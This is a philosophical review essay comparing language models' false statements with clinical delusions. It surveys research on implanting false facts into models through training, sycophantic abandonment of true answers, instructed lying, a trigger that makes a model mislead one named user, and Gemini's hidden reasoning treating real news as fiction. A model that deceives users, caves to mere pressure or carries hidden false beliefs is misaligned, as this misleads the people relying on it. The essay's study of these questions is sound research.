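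In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and ended with cobalt. He thought models came much closer on common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Models have improved greatly since then, so they probably now meet the conditions on many more topics.

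A model that says "Arctic fox" ten times out of ten passes the tests of consistency and of rarely denying the claim. Rewording the question does not show whether it would use the claim elsewhere or draw conclusions from it, so these ten answers alone do not establish a false belief*. The last condition allows a belief* to change in response to evidence but does not require it to. A false claim that the model repeated after every correction could therefore still be a belief*, and in that respect Schwitzgebel's conditions allow for something like a delusion.

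Schwitzgebel thinks that a model without conscious experience could at best be in between believing and not believing. He also places some patients with delusions in between, but because their conduct and feelings do not fit what they say. An unconscious model might act exactly as a believer would and still be in between, because it would feel nothing. According to *AI Wellbeing*, most theories of belief do not require consciousness. On those theories, such a model could be a full believer.

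### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that models do not think at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out the argument in *How LLMs Might Think*.

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

Here "thinking" includes having beliefs, so if the argument is sound, no false statement by a model expresses a belief. A thinker is rational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support its conclusion.

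They base the second premise on the evidence a model would have. They think its starting beliefs could only be about patterns in text, for example that the words "polar bear" often occur near "Greenland", and that such facts about words would not support a conclusion about Greenland's animals. They defend the first premise by imagining a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that it does not think than that it thinks so badly.

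Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A teacher who finds a mistake in a pupil's reasoning still thinks the pupil was reasoning. They examine three theories of inference and find that a bad inference is still an inference under each. Since making inferences is a form of thinking, they conclude that models do think if they are irrational.

Bortolotti's view that ordinary beliefs are often irrational doesn't refute the first premise, because Stoljar and Zhang require only that most of a thinker's inferences be correct. Superstitious people meet this standard, and so does a man with a single delusion who reasons well about everything else. Bortolotti herself requires beliefs to be somewhat sensitive to evidence, so she could agree with Stoljar and Zhang that something that never responds correctly to evidence has no beliefs.

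The reply from Gottlieb and colleagues also has a gap. Anyone who makes bad inferences does make inferences, but Stoljar and Zhang argue that if every inference we ascribed to a model would be a bad one, we have no good reason to ascribe any. The comparison with the teacher's pupil is unfair because the teacher has seen the pupil reason well in other work.

The second premise seems easier to attack. Most people who know Greenland's national animal learned it by reading or hearing about it. To someone who understands it, a sentence about Greenland is evidence about Greenland as well as about English. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that a model does not understand the sentence, but that would assume much of what they set out to prove. Interpretationists would add that a model that reliably answers questions about the world correctly is responding correctly to something.

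Gottlieb and colleagues think that if models think, they probably do so only by association. For example, if you got sick after eating a certain fish, its smell may make you feel ill even after you learn that the fish did not cause the sickness. Argument does not break the association, but smelling the fish repeatedly without getting sick may. They suggest testing whether a system thinks by association by looking at what can change its transitions from one thought to another. If reasons cannot change them, and only repeated exposure or reward and punishment can, the transitions are associative.

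They think models don't respond to reasons in this sense. Further training on text makes a model less likely to follow one word with another if the two seldom occur together. Training on human ratings makes it less likely to give answers that people dislike. Users can also make its choice of words more or less random, but this is closer to interfering with a brain than to persuading a person.

In a conversation, a user can give a model a reason to change its answer, such as that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model may then correct it. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the model is responding to a reason. They take a model's beliefs to be stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which do not change during a conversation. On their view, what the user says therefore cannot become one of the model's beliefs, so it cannot be the reason for which the model changes its answer.

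This would matter for the comparison with delusions, because if Flores is right that belief requires the capacity to respond to evidence, a purely associative model would have no beliefs, whereas the patients she describes would. Gottlieb and colleagues do not conclude that models lack beliefs. A person who could form no lasting memories could still be persuaded by an argument while she kept it in mind. Similarly, if a chatbot takes in a correction, uses it in later answers and explains why its earlier answer was wrong, the correction may not have to change its weights to count as something it has come to believe.

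### Which entity would have the belief

The dispute about weights depends partly on what we think the believer is. Millions of people may use one model at once, and it may answer them differently. We could ascribe a false belief to the model, to a single conversation, or to the persona that speaks in it.

Chalmers argues that users are talking to something tied to a conversation. In Congdon's summary, he rejects the model itself as the thing users talk to, because a set of numbers does nothing until a machine runs it. He also rejects any particular machine, because one machine serves many users and successive replies in a conversation may come from different machines. He allows that a company could replace the model halfway through a conversation without ending it. He identifies the thing users talk to as a "thread", a series of steps in which each step takes over the record of the conversation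 so far. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* compares this with an online shopping cart, which stays the same cart although computers around the world take turns running it.

Simon Goldstein takes a similar view, which he says he has defended with Harvey Lederman. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, he writes that each conversation is its own agent with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks much talk of role play comes from mistakenly looking for one set of beliefs that belongs to the whole model.

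Jonathan Birch, by contrast, thinks that the character a user meets is only a projection of the user's mind. Because several copies of a model may contribute to one conversation, he concludes that no single thing with a mind corresponds to the character. Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the possibility that characters have minds. Congdon accepts something like Chalmers's threads but doubts how much unity they have. Some systems send successive messages to different models, and a conversation could probably remain coherent even if two models alternated words.

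The choice affects how we describe an error. Suppose someone asks a language model to name Greenland's national animal in ten new conversations, and it answers "Arctic fox" seven times and "polar bear" three times.

| Who would have the belief | How to describe the ten answers |
|---|---|
| The model | One believer that contradicts itself, or is in between believing and not believing |
| Each conversation | Up to seven believers with a false belief and three with a true one |
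| The persona | One inconsistent believer if the same character appears each time, otherwise several |

If each conversation is a separate believer, conflicting answers from different conversations don't mean that any believer has contradicted itself. The tests in the last section, which ask a model the same question many times, would then measure how common a false belief is among many believers, like a survey of people who had all read the same books.

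Clinical cases have no clear counterpart to this problem. When LU's story changed within a week, her doctors could say that she had changed her mind, because she was the same patient. Even someone who describes living in two realities is one person who remembers both. A chatbot, however, may start each conversation with no record of earlier ones. If the conversation is the believer, a better answer in a new conversation does not show that the first believer was open to correction. To test that, we would have to present the evidence in the original conversation.

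## Models that hold to a falsehood when challenged

BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025), a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes an exchange between the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and an early version of Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before the model's release. Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, but its training text ended in 2024 and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes, and listed the "dead giveaways" in the pictures. He then noticed that he had not switched on its web search tool. Once it had searched the web, it wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised.

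Before the search, Gemini explained away each piece of evidence, much like the man who said that his doctor had three arms. But its suspicion was more reasonable than his. Without search, a chatbot sees only what a user types or uploads, and fake articles and photographs are easy to make, so Gemini had little reason to trust Karpathy's evidence. It accepted the same information from the search, which was a better source. Karpathy also wrote, in a post quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, that he may have had a version with an outdated system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts).

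This looks like a false belief by Schwitzgebel's conditions. Gemini kept to its claim, inferred from it that genuine Wikipedia pages must be fakes, and dropped the claim when it found good evidence against it. But the case is only an anecdote, and one commenter on Karpathy's post compared the model to an improvising actor. Gemini's training text must contain many scenes where someone sees through a hoax, and it may have been continuing one of them.

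In later, odder reports, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning treats real information as fictional or hypothetical, even when its answer seems normal. The model writes out this reasoning before it answers, and users can read at least a summary of it. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a forum post, the writer asked who leads the US Department of War. Gemini gave a reasonable answer, Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the news reports it found as "alternate reality or satire". When the writer asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the reasoning assumed they wanted a forecast written as news. Alice Blair, who writes a nonfiction newsletter about AI, found that Gemini's reasoning had treated her text as "a purely fictional scenario", though it returned the edits she wanted without mentioning this.

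These cases are closer to imagining. Gemini reasons within a story set in 2026 and still gives sensible answers. But Currie thinks that patients mistake their imaginings for beliefs, whereas Gemini's reasoning openly treats the present as a scenario. Frankish's notion of acceptance fits better, because Gemini seems to believe that the year is 2024 but uses the claim that it is 2026 as a premise for the task, as a lawyer can argue from the premise that her client is innocent without believing it.

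One user reported that Gemini often doubted the date even after a web search, which makes the end of Karpathy's story less clear. When Gemini apologised to him, it may have changed its mind or only started to play along. The two accounts of the exchange don't include its reasoning for the apology.

### False facts that researchers implant

Anecdotes like these can't show how deep a model's mistake goes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put false claims into models and then tested "belief depth", meaning how far the models treated the claims like genuine knowledge. They used 24 claims, sorted into four grades of plausibility, and ran most tests on Llama 3.3 70B.

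| Grade | Example of a false claim | Conflict with what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports, but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
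| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim. They asserted it in a persuasive system prompt, edited the weights that seem to store the relevant fact, or trained the model further on invented articles and textbooks written as if the claim were true. Belief depth has three parts: how widely the model uses the claim, whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

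To measure how widely a model used a claim, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, this should affect the software it writes for a smart oven, its safety advice for commercial bakeries and its rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the falsehood or the truth. Models that got the claim from a prompt or from invented documents usually relied on it, except when it was egregious, while edited models mostly did not. The effects could extend to loosely related questions. For example, a model trained on the claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence advised a university to add cognitive psychology to its master's degree in finance.

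The judge skipped answers that were ambiguous between the true and the false claim. The results therefore don't show how often a model was somewhere between the two, which is what Schwitzgebel would most want to know.

Models given a false claim in a prompt and models trained on it responded differently when challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed, then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should say what it actually believed. The model with the claim in its prompt corrected itself, but the model trained on invented documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. In a four-turn debate, an opposing model objected that such a narrow vote could hardly have changed the law at once, and the trained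 model replied with details from the documents about high turnout in rural counties.

Models generally held to claims they had learned from documents under both scrutiny and debate, unless the claims contradicted basic knowledge. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference. A model trained on the baking claim noted that 350°F is the usual advice and still settled on 450°F. Models held less firmly to the egregious claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. If we described the model as we described patients, we would say it was in between believing the law and not believing it.

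The researchers used probes, simple statistical classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. After either prompting or document training, a standard probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for egregious claims. It therefore could not distinguish the claims that collapsed under questioning from those that survived. The researchers then taught a smaller model 20 true and 20 false claims and trained a probe to separate them. This probe caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training text ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers caution that it may have detected quirks of the invented documents rather than disbelief, since those documents used more words expressing surprise.

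Two further experiments compared belief with pretending. A model prompted to pretend that a claim was true passed many of the same tests as the trained models. But when a wrong answer would cause real harm, it dropped the falsehood much more often than they did, at least for subtle claims and claims about past events. Bortolotti uses the same kind of contrast to distinguish delusions from imaginings.

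In the other experiment, the researchers added a warning to every invented document that its contents were false. The models could recognise this when asked, yet training on the documents still implanted all but the egregious claims. Training on conversations in which the model was told to pretend did not implant them. The result with the warnings recalls the Spinozan theory that we believe whatever we represent unless we make the effort to reject it. But pretending also involves representing a claim, so on that theory it should have produced belief too.

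### How implanted claims respond to evidence

When Slocum and colleagues also showed the trained models facts that contradicted the implanted claim, the models usually kept the claim by finding vague ways to reconcile the two, often saying that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". They gave up the claim much more often when they used a search tool and it returned a detailed account of the truth. Evidence from a user had less effect than evidence from a search, but it had more effect when the user presented it with more authority. Karpathy's conversation followed the same pattern.

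Yielding to a search result is not always a sign of good judgment, however. When the tool returned a detailed false account, the original, untrained model often switched from the truth to the falsehood. For most grades of claim, it did so about as often as the trained models accepted the truth. A model that accepted whatever the tool returned would also give up its false claims when the tool was right.

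Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They mainly measured the belief rate, the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without naming the prompt as its source in the answer or its written reasoning. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

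The starting figure is low partly because the researchers leave out cases in which the model cites the prompt. In one of their tests, the original model acted on the claim 30 per cent of the time, but only 8 per cent of the time without citing the prompt. Citing a source is weak evidence of disbelief, since a visitor who says "the leaflet says that the museum opens at nine" usually expects it to open at nine.

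In the push-back test, a user asked the model about the claim, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite and told the model to correct itself. The researchers counted the claim as held only if the model asserted it at the start and after both rebuttals. The trained model met this standard more often than a model given the claim in an ordinary prompt, but less often than a model trained on documents about that claim alone.

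Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. When the original model read an answer asserting a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" became more prominent in its activity. In the trained model, a false claim from the prompt produced no more of these words than a true one. Further training that rewarded the model for never mentioning the prompt raised the belief rate again, but the researchers warn that this may have taught it to hide its source without changing what it believed. When they say a model believes a claim, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

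### Resistance for and against belief

In both studies, a model that keeps its claim when challenged scores higher for belief, but in the debate over delusions, resistance to evidence is a reason to deny that a state is a belief. A model that defended a falsehood against every possible challenge would do very well on Slocum and colleagues' test of robustness. On Flores's view, though, it might not believe the falsehood, because it might lack the capacity to respond to evidence.

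The criteria conflict only if we treat all challenges alike. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish between a model changing its answer because a user expresses doubt without giving a reason and changing it because of new evidence. In one of their examples, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then calls him a poet when the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In the other, a model wrongly names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then corrects its answer to Max Bruch after reading a reference note about the piece.

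A belief should survive the first kind of challenge but give way to enough evidence. The table sorts the cases by what the challenger offered and how the speaker responded.

| | The speaker gives up the claim | The speaker keeps the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Good evidence** | Gemini after it searched the web; document-trained models whose search returned a full account of the truth; LU, who doubted that she was dead after clinicians reasoned with her | The man who said that his doctor had three arms; document-trained models that reconciled contradictory facts with their claim |
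| **Mere pressure** | The model that changed "musician" to "poet"; models with the Kansas claim in their prompt, when told to say what they actually believed | Document-trained models given the same instruction |

The clearest evidence of belief is a speaker keeping a claim under pressure (bottom right) but giving it up for good evidence (top left). Models trained on plausible falsehoods come fairly close to this pattern, although only some kinds of evidence changed their answers. A speaker who keeps the claim in both cases (right-hand column) resembles a patient with a delusion. One who gives it up in both cases (left-hand column) probably has no settled view, or follows whatever it heard last.

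Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, say that we should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. By that standard, Gemini's first refusal belongs near the border between the two rows, because Karpathy's articles were genuine but Gemini could not check them. The push-back test, in which the user says that authoritative references exist but does not show them, belongs there too. In that test, a model may keep a false claim out of sensible caution about an unsupported report, or drop it out of reasonable deference.

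We also learn little from a single response about whether a model can respond to evidence. Gemini would have seemed unable to if Karpathy had never turned on the search tool. Researchers need to challenge the same claim in different ways.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, did this with 36 invented scenarios, each built around one claim, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. They added relevant evidence, a demand from somebody with an interest in the outcome, both or neither. The evidence and the demand always favoured the same conclusion, so a change of answer alone could not show which had caused it. They separate the effect of evidence, E, from the effect of pressure, P:

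E = ½[(r₁₀ − r₀₀) + (r₁₁ − r₀₁)]

P = ½[(r₀₁ − r₀₀) + (r₁₁ − r₁₀)]

Here r is the probability the model assigns to the favoured conclusion. The first subscript is 1 if the prompt contains the evidence, and the second is 1 if it contains the pressure. Suppose r is 40 per cent with neither, 60 with evidence alone, 45 with pressure alone and 65 with both. Then E is 20 points and P is 5, so the evidence moved the model more than the pressure did.

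Guo and Cui also asked models for a choice (support, oppose or uncertain) and a recommended action, and scored both on a similar measure that runs from −1 to 1. When the small model Qwen3 8B made a choice, it responded more to evidence (0.35) than to pressure (0.12). When it recommended an action, evidence had no clear effect (−0.04) but pressure did (0.18). The model could therefore go in different rows of the table depending on how the researchers asked the question. This is similar to what happens with patients whose actions don't match their words, though the model's recommendation is still only text.

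Standing firm can also be misleading, because a model that doesn't give in to pressure may still be affected by it. When the researchers told another model, Gemma 3 12B, to ignore pressure, its stated probabilities moved less towards what the user demanded but changed more overall, because some moved the opposite way.

### Giving up true answers under pressure

Models often abandon correct answers when users object. Ma and colleagues asked four small models questions from four datasets. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a relevant reference note. In a variant, the user presented the note's content as a personal opinion.

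| Model | Dropped a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user gave the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up true answers under pressure more often than they corrected false ones in response to evidence. Many of those true answers may have been little better than guesses, in which case the models had no belief to abandon.

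The averages combine very different correction rates. In a dataset made up largely of questions that invite common misconceptions, the reference notes corrected only 7 to 17 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 59 to 68 per cent on questions about little-known people and things. Misconceptions that many people repeat in a model's training text may be particularly hard to correct. But the notes on these questions came from retrieved Wikipedia pages, and some may not have settled the question. Although resistance to correction makes these the cases most like delusions, the comparison would still be weak, because the psychiatric definition excludes convictions that a person shares with their community, and many people share these misconceptions.

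Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On fact-checking questions, this reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave up correct answers by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected wrong answers after a reference note by 54 points. When they trained it to accept evidence on arithmetic problems, it corrected more errors but also gave in to pressure more often. Training for both at once helped only partly. A developer who rewards only firmness could therefore make a model less likely to correct its errors, and in that way more like a patient with a delusion.

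Shapira and colleagues found a similar connection in larger models. They compared how often a model adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often it adopted the same answer from a source that the prompt described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 took the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and the reliable source's 27 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 does much better on a measure of resistance to users alone, but it also rejected most suggestions from the reliable source.

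Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models give in only to be agreeable, in which case they should give in less when the user cannot see the answer. The researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers and would score them for accuracy. The user's false claim influenced the models about as much as before, even though the researchers had checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information when it mattered. This suggests that models treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. Other results support this explanation. Models followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved, and when a user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's.

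If this is right, a model that drops a true answer may have changed its belief for a bad reason, rather than hidden it to please someone. This makes the bottom left of the table ambiguous, because a model there may have had a belief and lost it too easily.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text, and reports that the form of the pressure matters more than its strength. Models gave in to plain statements 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 45 per cent for appeals to authority and 40 per cent for social pressure. If models gave in because they were updating on evidence, an authority's word should normally have counted for more than a bare statement, so that explanation doesn't fit every experiment. Models may take a plain statement as a fact about the situation, whereas an appeal to authority makes it obvious that someone is trying to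 persuade them.

### Whether a persistent falsehood could be a lie

A model might also keep asserting a falsehood that it does not believe. Smith and colleagues found that a plain instruction could make Gemini claim to be Qwen. They discuss a definition under which a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. Someone with a delusion is not lying in this sense, however unreasonable the claim, and neither is a model with a mistaken belief.

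*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes lying from hallucination by intent. In its experiments, the system prompt either told the model to mislead or gave it a role with a motive for doing so, such as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. The probability of lying is then

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

where P(truth) is the total probability the model gives to all the correct answers. If a model with such instructions gives the correct answers a probability of 0.3, the probability of lying is 0.7. But a refusal to answer, or nonsense, would also count towards that 0.7. The formula also assumes that the instruction created the intent, so it is no help with a model that keeps asserting a falsehood when nobody has told it to deceive.

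One test for such a model is to ask the same question where it has no apparent reason to deceive. If it then answers correctly, it had the knowledge, and the earlier falsehood might have been a lie. But the falsehood might also have been a recoverable error of the kind that rewording corrects, or the first setting might have changed what the model believed, as the instruction about Qwen seems to have done. Smith and colleagues give another case where the test is inconclusive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice would answer Bob correctly, but it would probably be producing a trained response to a name, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

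Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether the behaviour depends on what the listener believes. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have deceived its owner about needing the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, this suggests only a learned habit. A model that lied to achieve something should sometimes change its story when the listener sees through it, and should have no reason to lie to someone who already knows the truth. If it repeats the same falsehood whatever the listener knows, it is more likely to be mistaken or repeating a trained response.

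A model's written reasoning is a more direct source. If it records the true answer and a plan to hide it, that is strong evidence of a lie. Smith and colleagues think such evidence is sound for current models but may not remain so. Gemini's reasoning about the date counts against lying, because its doubts about the present appeared in text outside its answer. If Gemini took the news about Hegseth to be fiction, then it told the user in its answers something true that it believed to be false, which is a lie on the bare definition. But it is more natural to say that Gemini was playing along with what it took to be the user's scenario.

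Karpathy's conversation gives a further reason to think that Gemini was not lying to him. He knew the date throughout, and Gemini changed its claim only when it ran a search itself. If Gemini had known that the year was 2025 and had been trying to deceive him, it would have learned nothing new from the search, and the search made him no harder to deceive. Gemini could have decided that the deception was no longer worth continuing, but it is simpler to suppose that it learned the year from the search.

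## Whether a model's actions and internal states match its false statements

Suppose a chatbot answers "Arctic fox" whenever someone asks it for Greenland's national animal, but puts a polar bear on the cover when asked to design a booklet about Greenland's national symbols. Its actions don't match its statements. Patients can show a similar mismatch, like the man who feared the CIA but went out for an ice cream. With a model, researchers can also look for a mismatch in its internal states, by recording its activity while it writes "Arctic fox" and checking for signs of the polar bear.

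We should expect different results depending on what state, if any, lies behind the falsehood.

| If the false statement expresses... | In other tasks, the model should... | The model's internal activity should... |
|---|---|---|
| a belief | rely on the falsehood about as often as on true things it states equally firmly | look much as it does when the model states something true |
| an imagining, or a part the model is playing | rely on it within the story, but drop it when a mistake would matter | still carry the true answer, which guides other tasks |
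| something in between | rely on it in some kinds of task but not in others | show a mixture |

The internal evidence matters mainly to people who think of a belief as something stored.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen responses

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number could account for both what a model says and what it decides. They used three kinds of case: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments in which one group might score higher than another. Nine models gave 16 responses to each case, with 500 cases of each kind. Three responses were judgments of probability, including a plain percentage. The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient is ill.

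For each case, they inferred a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for how strongly the model believes that, say, the patient is ill. They linked it to each decision by the formula

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z)

where Pr(yes | z) is the chance that the model says yes, and logit(z) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(z ÷ (1 − z)). The values α and β describe how a particular model makes a particular decision. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. If β is large, the model switches sharply from no to yes at some threshold, and if it is close to zero, the belief hardly matters. The threshold is the value of z at which a yes and a no are equally likely, which happens when logit(z) = −α ÷ β.

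After fitting these values on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the probability judgments alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the probability judgments from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses. Predictions for weaker models were much worse because their decisions rose only weakly and erratically with z. In the best models, the stated percentage alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other responses combined.

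They also tried describing each case with two numbers instead of one. If a model kept one account for talking and another for deciding, like Bleuler's double bookkeeper, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference for any of the nine models. This is good evidence against double bookkeeping on these tasks, and an interpretationist could reasonably say that the stronger models believe what their percentages express. It is weaker evidence that the models aren't playing a part, because a model only playing a careful doctor could be just as consistent, and none of the sixteen prompts took it out of that role.

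### Stating 60 per cent and refusing the bet

Smolin and Wilder ask what to make of a model that gives an event a probability of 60 per cent but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. In their bet, the model gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not, so at 60 per cent it would gain an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points by accepting. Accepting gains points on average whenever the probability is above one third, so the refusal seems to contradict the probability the model gave.

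The formula suggests two ways the model might still have the belief. One is that its decisions may be partly random. If α is 0.69 and β is 1 for this bet, the threshold is one third, which is correct, but at 60 per cent the model still refuses one bet in four. If α is 3.47 and β is 5, the threshold is the same, but the model refuses less than one bet in two hundred.

The model may instead have its threshold in the wrong place. If it regularly refuses bets below 65 per cent and accepts them above it, it is following its belief, though it misapplies the odds or dislikes risk. Anyone who knows its threshold can predict its next bet. In the experiments, weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice when the prompt gave them a probability threshold. The strongest models showed little of this effect. We would have more reason to doubt that the 60 per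 cent meant anything if the model's bets were unrelated to its percentages.

A model's statement and its decision may also come from different runs of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times and asked for a percentage five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the runs of reasoning. If we follow Chalmers and ascribe beliefs to a single conversation, a statement in one conversation and a decision in another may express two slightly different beliefs. Most studies of the gap between words and decisions compare separate conversations, so they may overstate the gap.

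### Where statements and decisions diverge

A stricter test comes from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). If a model's stated probability reflects everything it has concluded about a patient, then once we know that probability, the model's decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. For example, a model might give many patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnose only some of them. If those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out.

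The researchers ran the test on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and every combination failed. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Some of the smaller reduction may be due to rounding, since a model that gives "30 per cent" for both 27 and 33 leaves out detail that can still affect its decisions.

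In these tests, as with the man who bought an ice cream, conduct fitted the facts better than words did. But his words and conduct flatly conflicted, whereas a model's percentage and its decision usually pointed the same way. Passing the test would not have proved that a model believed its percentages, because, as Yamin and colleagues note, a model that gave random percentages and made random decisions would also pass. They therefore also checked whether a model's decisions moved with its stated probabilities, and found that they clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. Even a model that passed both tests might be misreporting what it thinks.

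Older models showed larger gaps. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely future events were, then had them bet on those events at a forecasting site's odds. The prompt stressed that they should bet in line with their beliefs. Most of the models could work out the right bet on a coin toss. But on real events, each model bet on the side its own stated confidence favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not.

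If the models saw the site's odds only when they bet, and reasonably trusted those odds over their own estimates, that could explain small bets. It could not explain bets on the opposite side, because trusting the odds would move a model's estimate towards the site's figure but not past it. Changing the payoff rule also rarely changed the side a model chose, so the bets seem to have followed something stable other than the stated confidence. Of all these results on uncertain events, this one looks most like a model stating one estimate and acting on another.

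The same models often answered trivia questions from memory when their confidence was close to zero, although they could have used a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which models gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer made it better not to answer.

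However, there is also evidence that a model's confidence affects what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. They measured the models' confidence in their answers, then asked the questions again with the option of not answering. Low confidence in the first round strongly predicted a refusal to answer in the second. The researchers also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. It declined fewer questions when they pushed the activity towards the pattern typical of confident answers, and more when they pushed it the other way.

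They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined to answer only 4 per cent of the time, which is the behaviour the study of penalties describes. The two findings are compatible if models use their confidence to choose which questions to skip but skip far too few. If so, a false answer that a model gives with high internal confidence could reasonably count as a false belief, and one it gives with low confidence is probably a guess.

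### Walking into a wall

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked about the same position separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

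To measure such mismatches over 3,194 moves, they estimated the model's position from its internal activity and inferred from its moves which squares it seemed to value. The belief-action gap is the value of the best move according to these estimates minus the value of the move the model made. The gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 after it had written out its reasoning. The model's position became harder to read from its activity as it reasoned, so a clearer internal representation of its position does not explain the smaller gap.

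Measuring the gap requires an estimate of the model's goals, and the researchers' estimates were poor. In positions not used for fitting, these estimates predicted 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Errors in the estimates may therefore account for part of the gap.

Dutta's account of double bookkeeping predicts that reflection should bring a patient's conduct closer to what he says, and reasoning similarly brought the model's moves closer to its statements in the maze. But the model made a foolish move despite saying something true, whereas the patient acts sensibly despite saying something false. The model's mismatch is no reason to conclude that it only imagined the wall. Schwitzgebel could say that it was in between believing and not believing that the way was blocked, but three moves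 are too few to rule out a slip.

### Knowing the facts and still answering wrongly

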